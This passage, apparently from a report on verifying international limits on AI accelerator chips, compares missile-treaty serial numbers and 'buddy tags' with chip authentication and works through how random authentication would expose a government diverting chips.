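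A unique identifier under these treaties was a serial number that the owner applied using its own methods. It had no glitter, secret key or other feature to prevent copying. The two sides listed the numbers in a shared database and notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could compare a missile's number with the database. This system tracked individual missiles from the factory to destruction but authenticated them only weakly.

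Ordinary numbers were good enough for the missile treaties partly because the parties had other ways to count weapons. Satellites could see silos, submarines and bombers, and large missiles are difficult to build and test in secret. An accelerator fits in a suitcase, so a painted number would be much less useful on it. A treaty covering accelerators would need stronger tags than the missile treaties used, and satellites would still help less.

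Researchers have kept looking for tags that owners would accept. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) revisited the "buddy tag", which stays beside a warhead rather than attached to it. When inspectors announce a visit, the owner must show one tag for each warhead at the site. A motion sensor in the tag reveals whether anyone brought it there after the announcement. Inspectors can therefore check a limit on warhead numbers without touching a warhead, but a buddy tag can't show whether the object beside it is a real warhead.

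### How much authentication adds

The value of authentication depends on how complete the register is. For example, a country might have 10,000 chips, and its government might want 1,000 of them for a secret project.

If all 10,000 chips are on the register, the diverter has to take the 1,000 from declared sites. An ordinary count will reveal the gaps unless the diverter fills them with dummies, and authenticating 30 chips at random would then have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one dummy. The diverter could instead claim to have destroyed the missing chips, but inspectors could prevent this by authenticating every chip before shredding it. Without authentication, both tricks would work, and even a careful count would give the inspectors false confidence.

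If the government kept the 1,000 chips off the register from the start, it needs no dummies or false certificates, and tests at the declared sites will find nothing wrong. But if sales records, an informant or a lucky search lead inspectors to the right building, one unregistered chip is enough to prove the violation.
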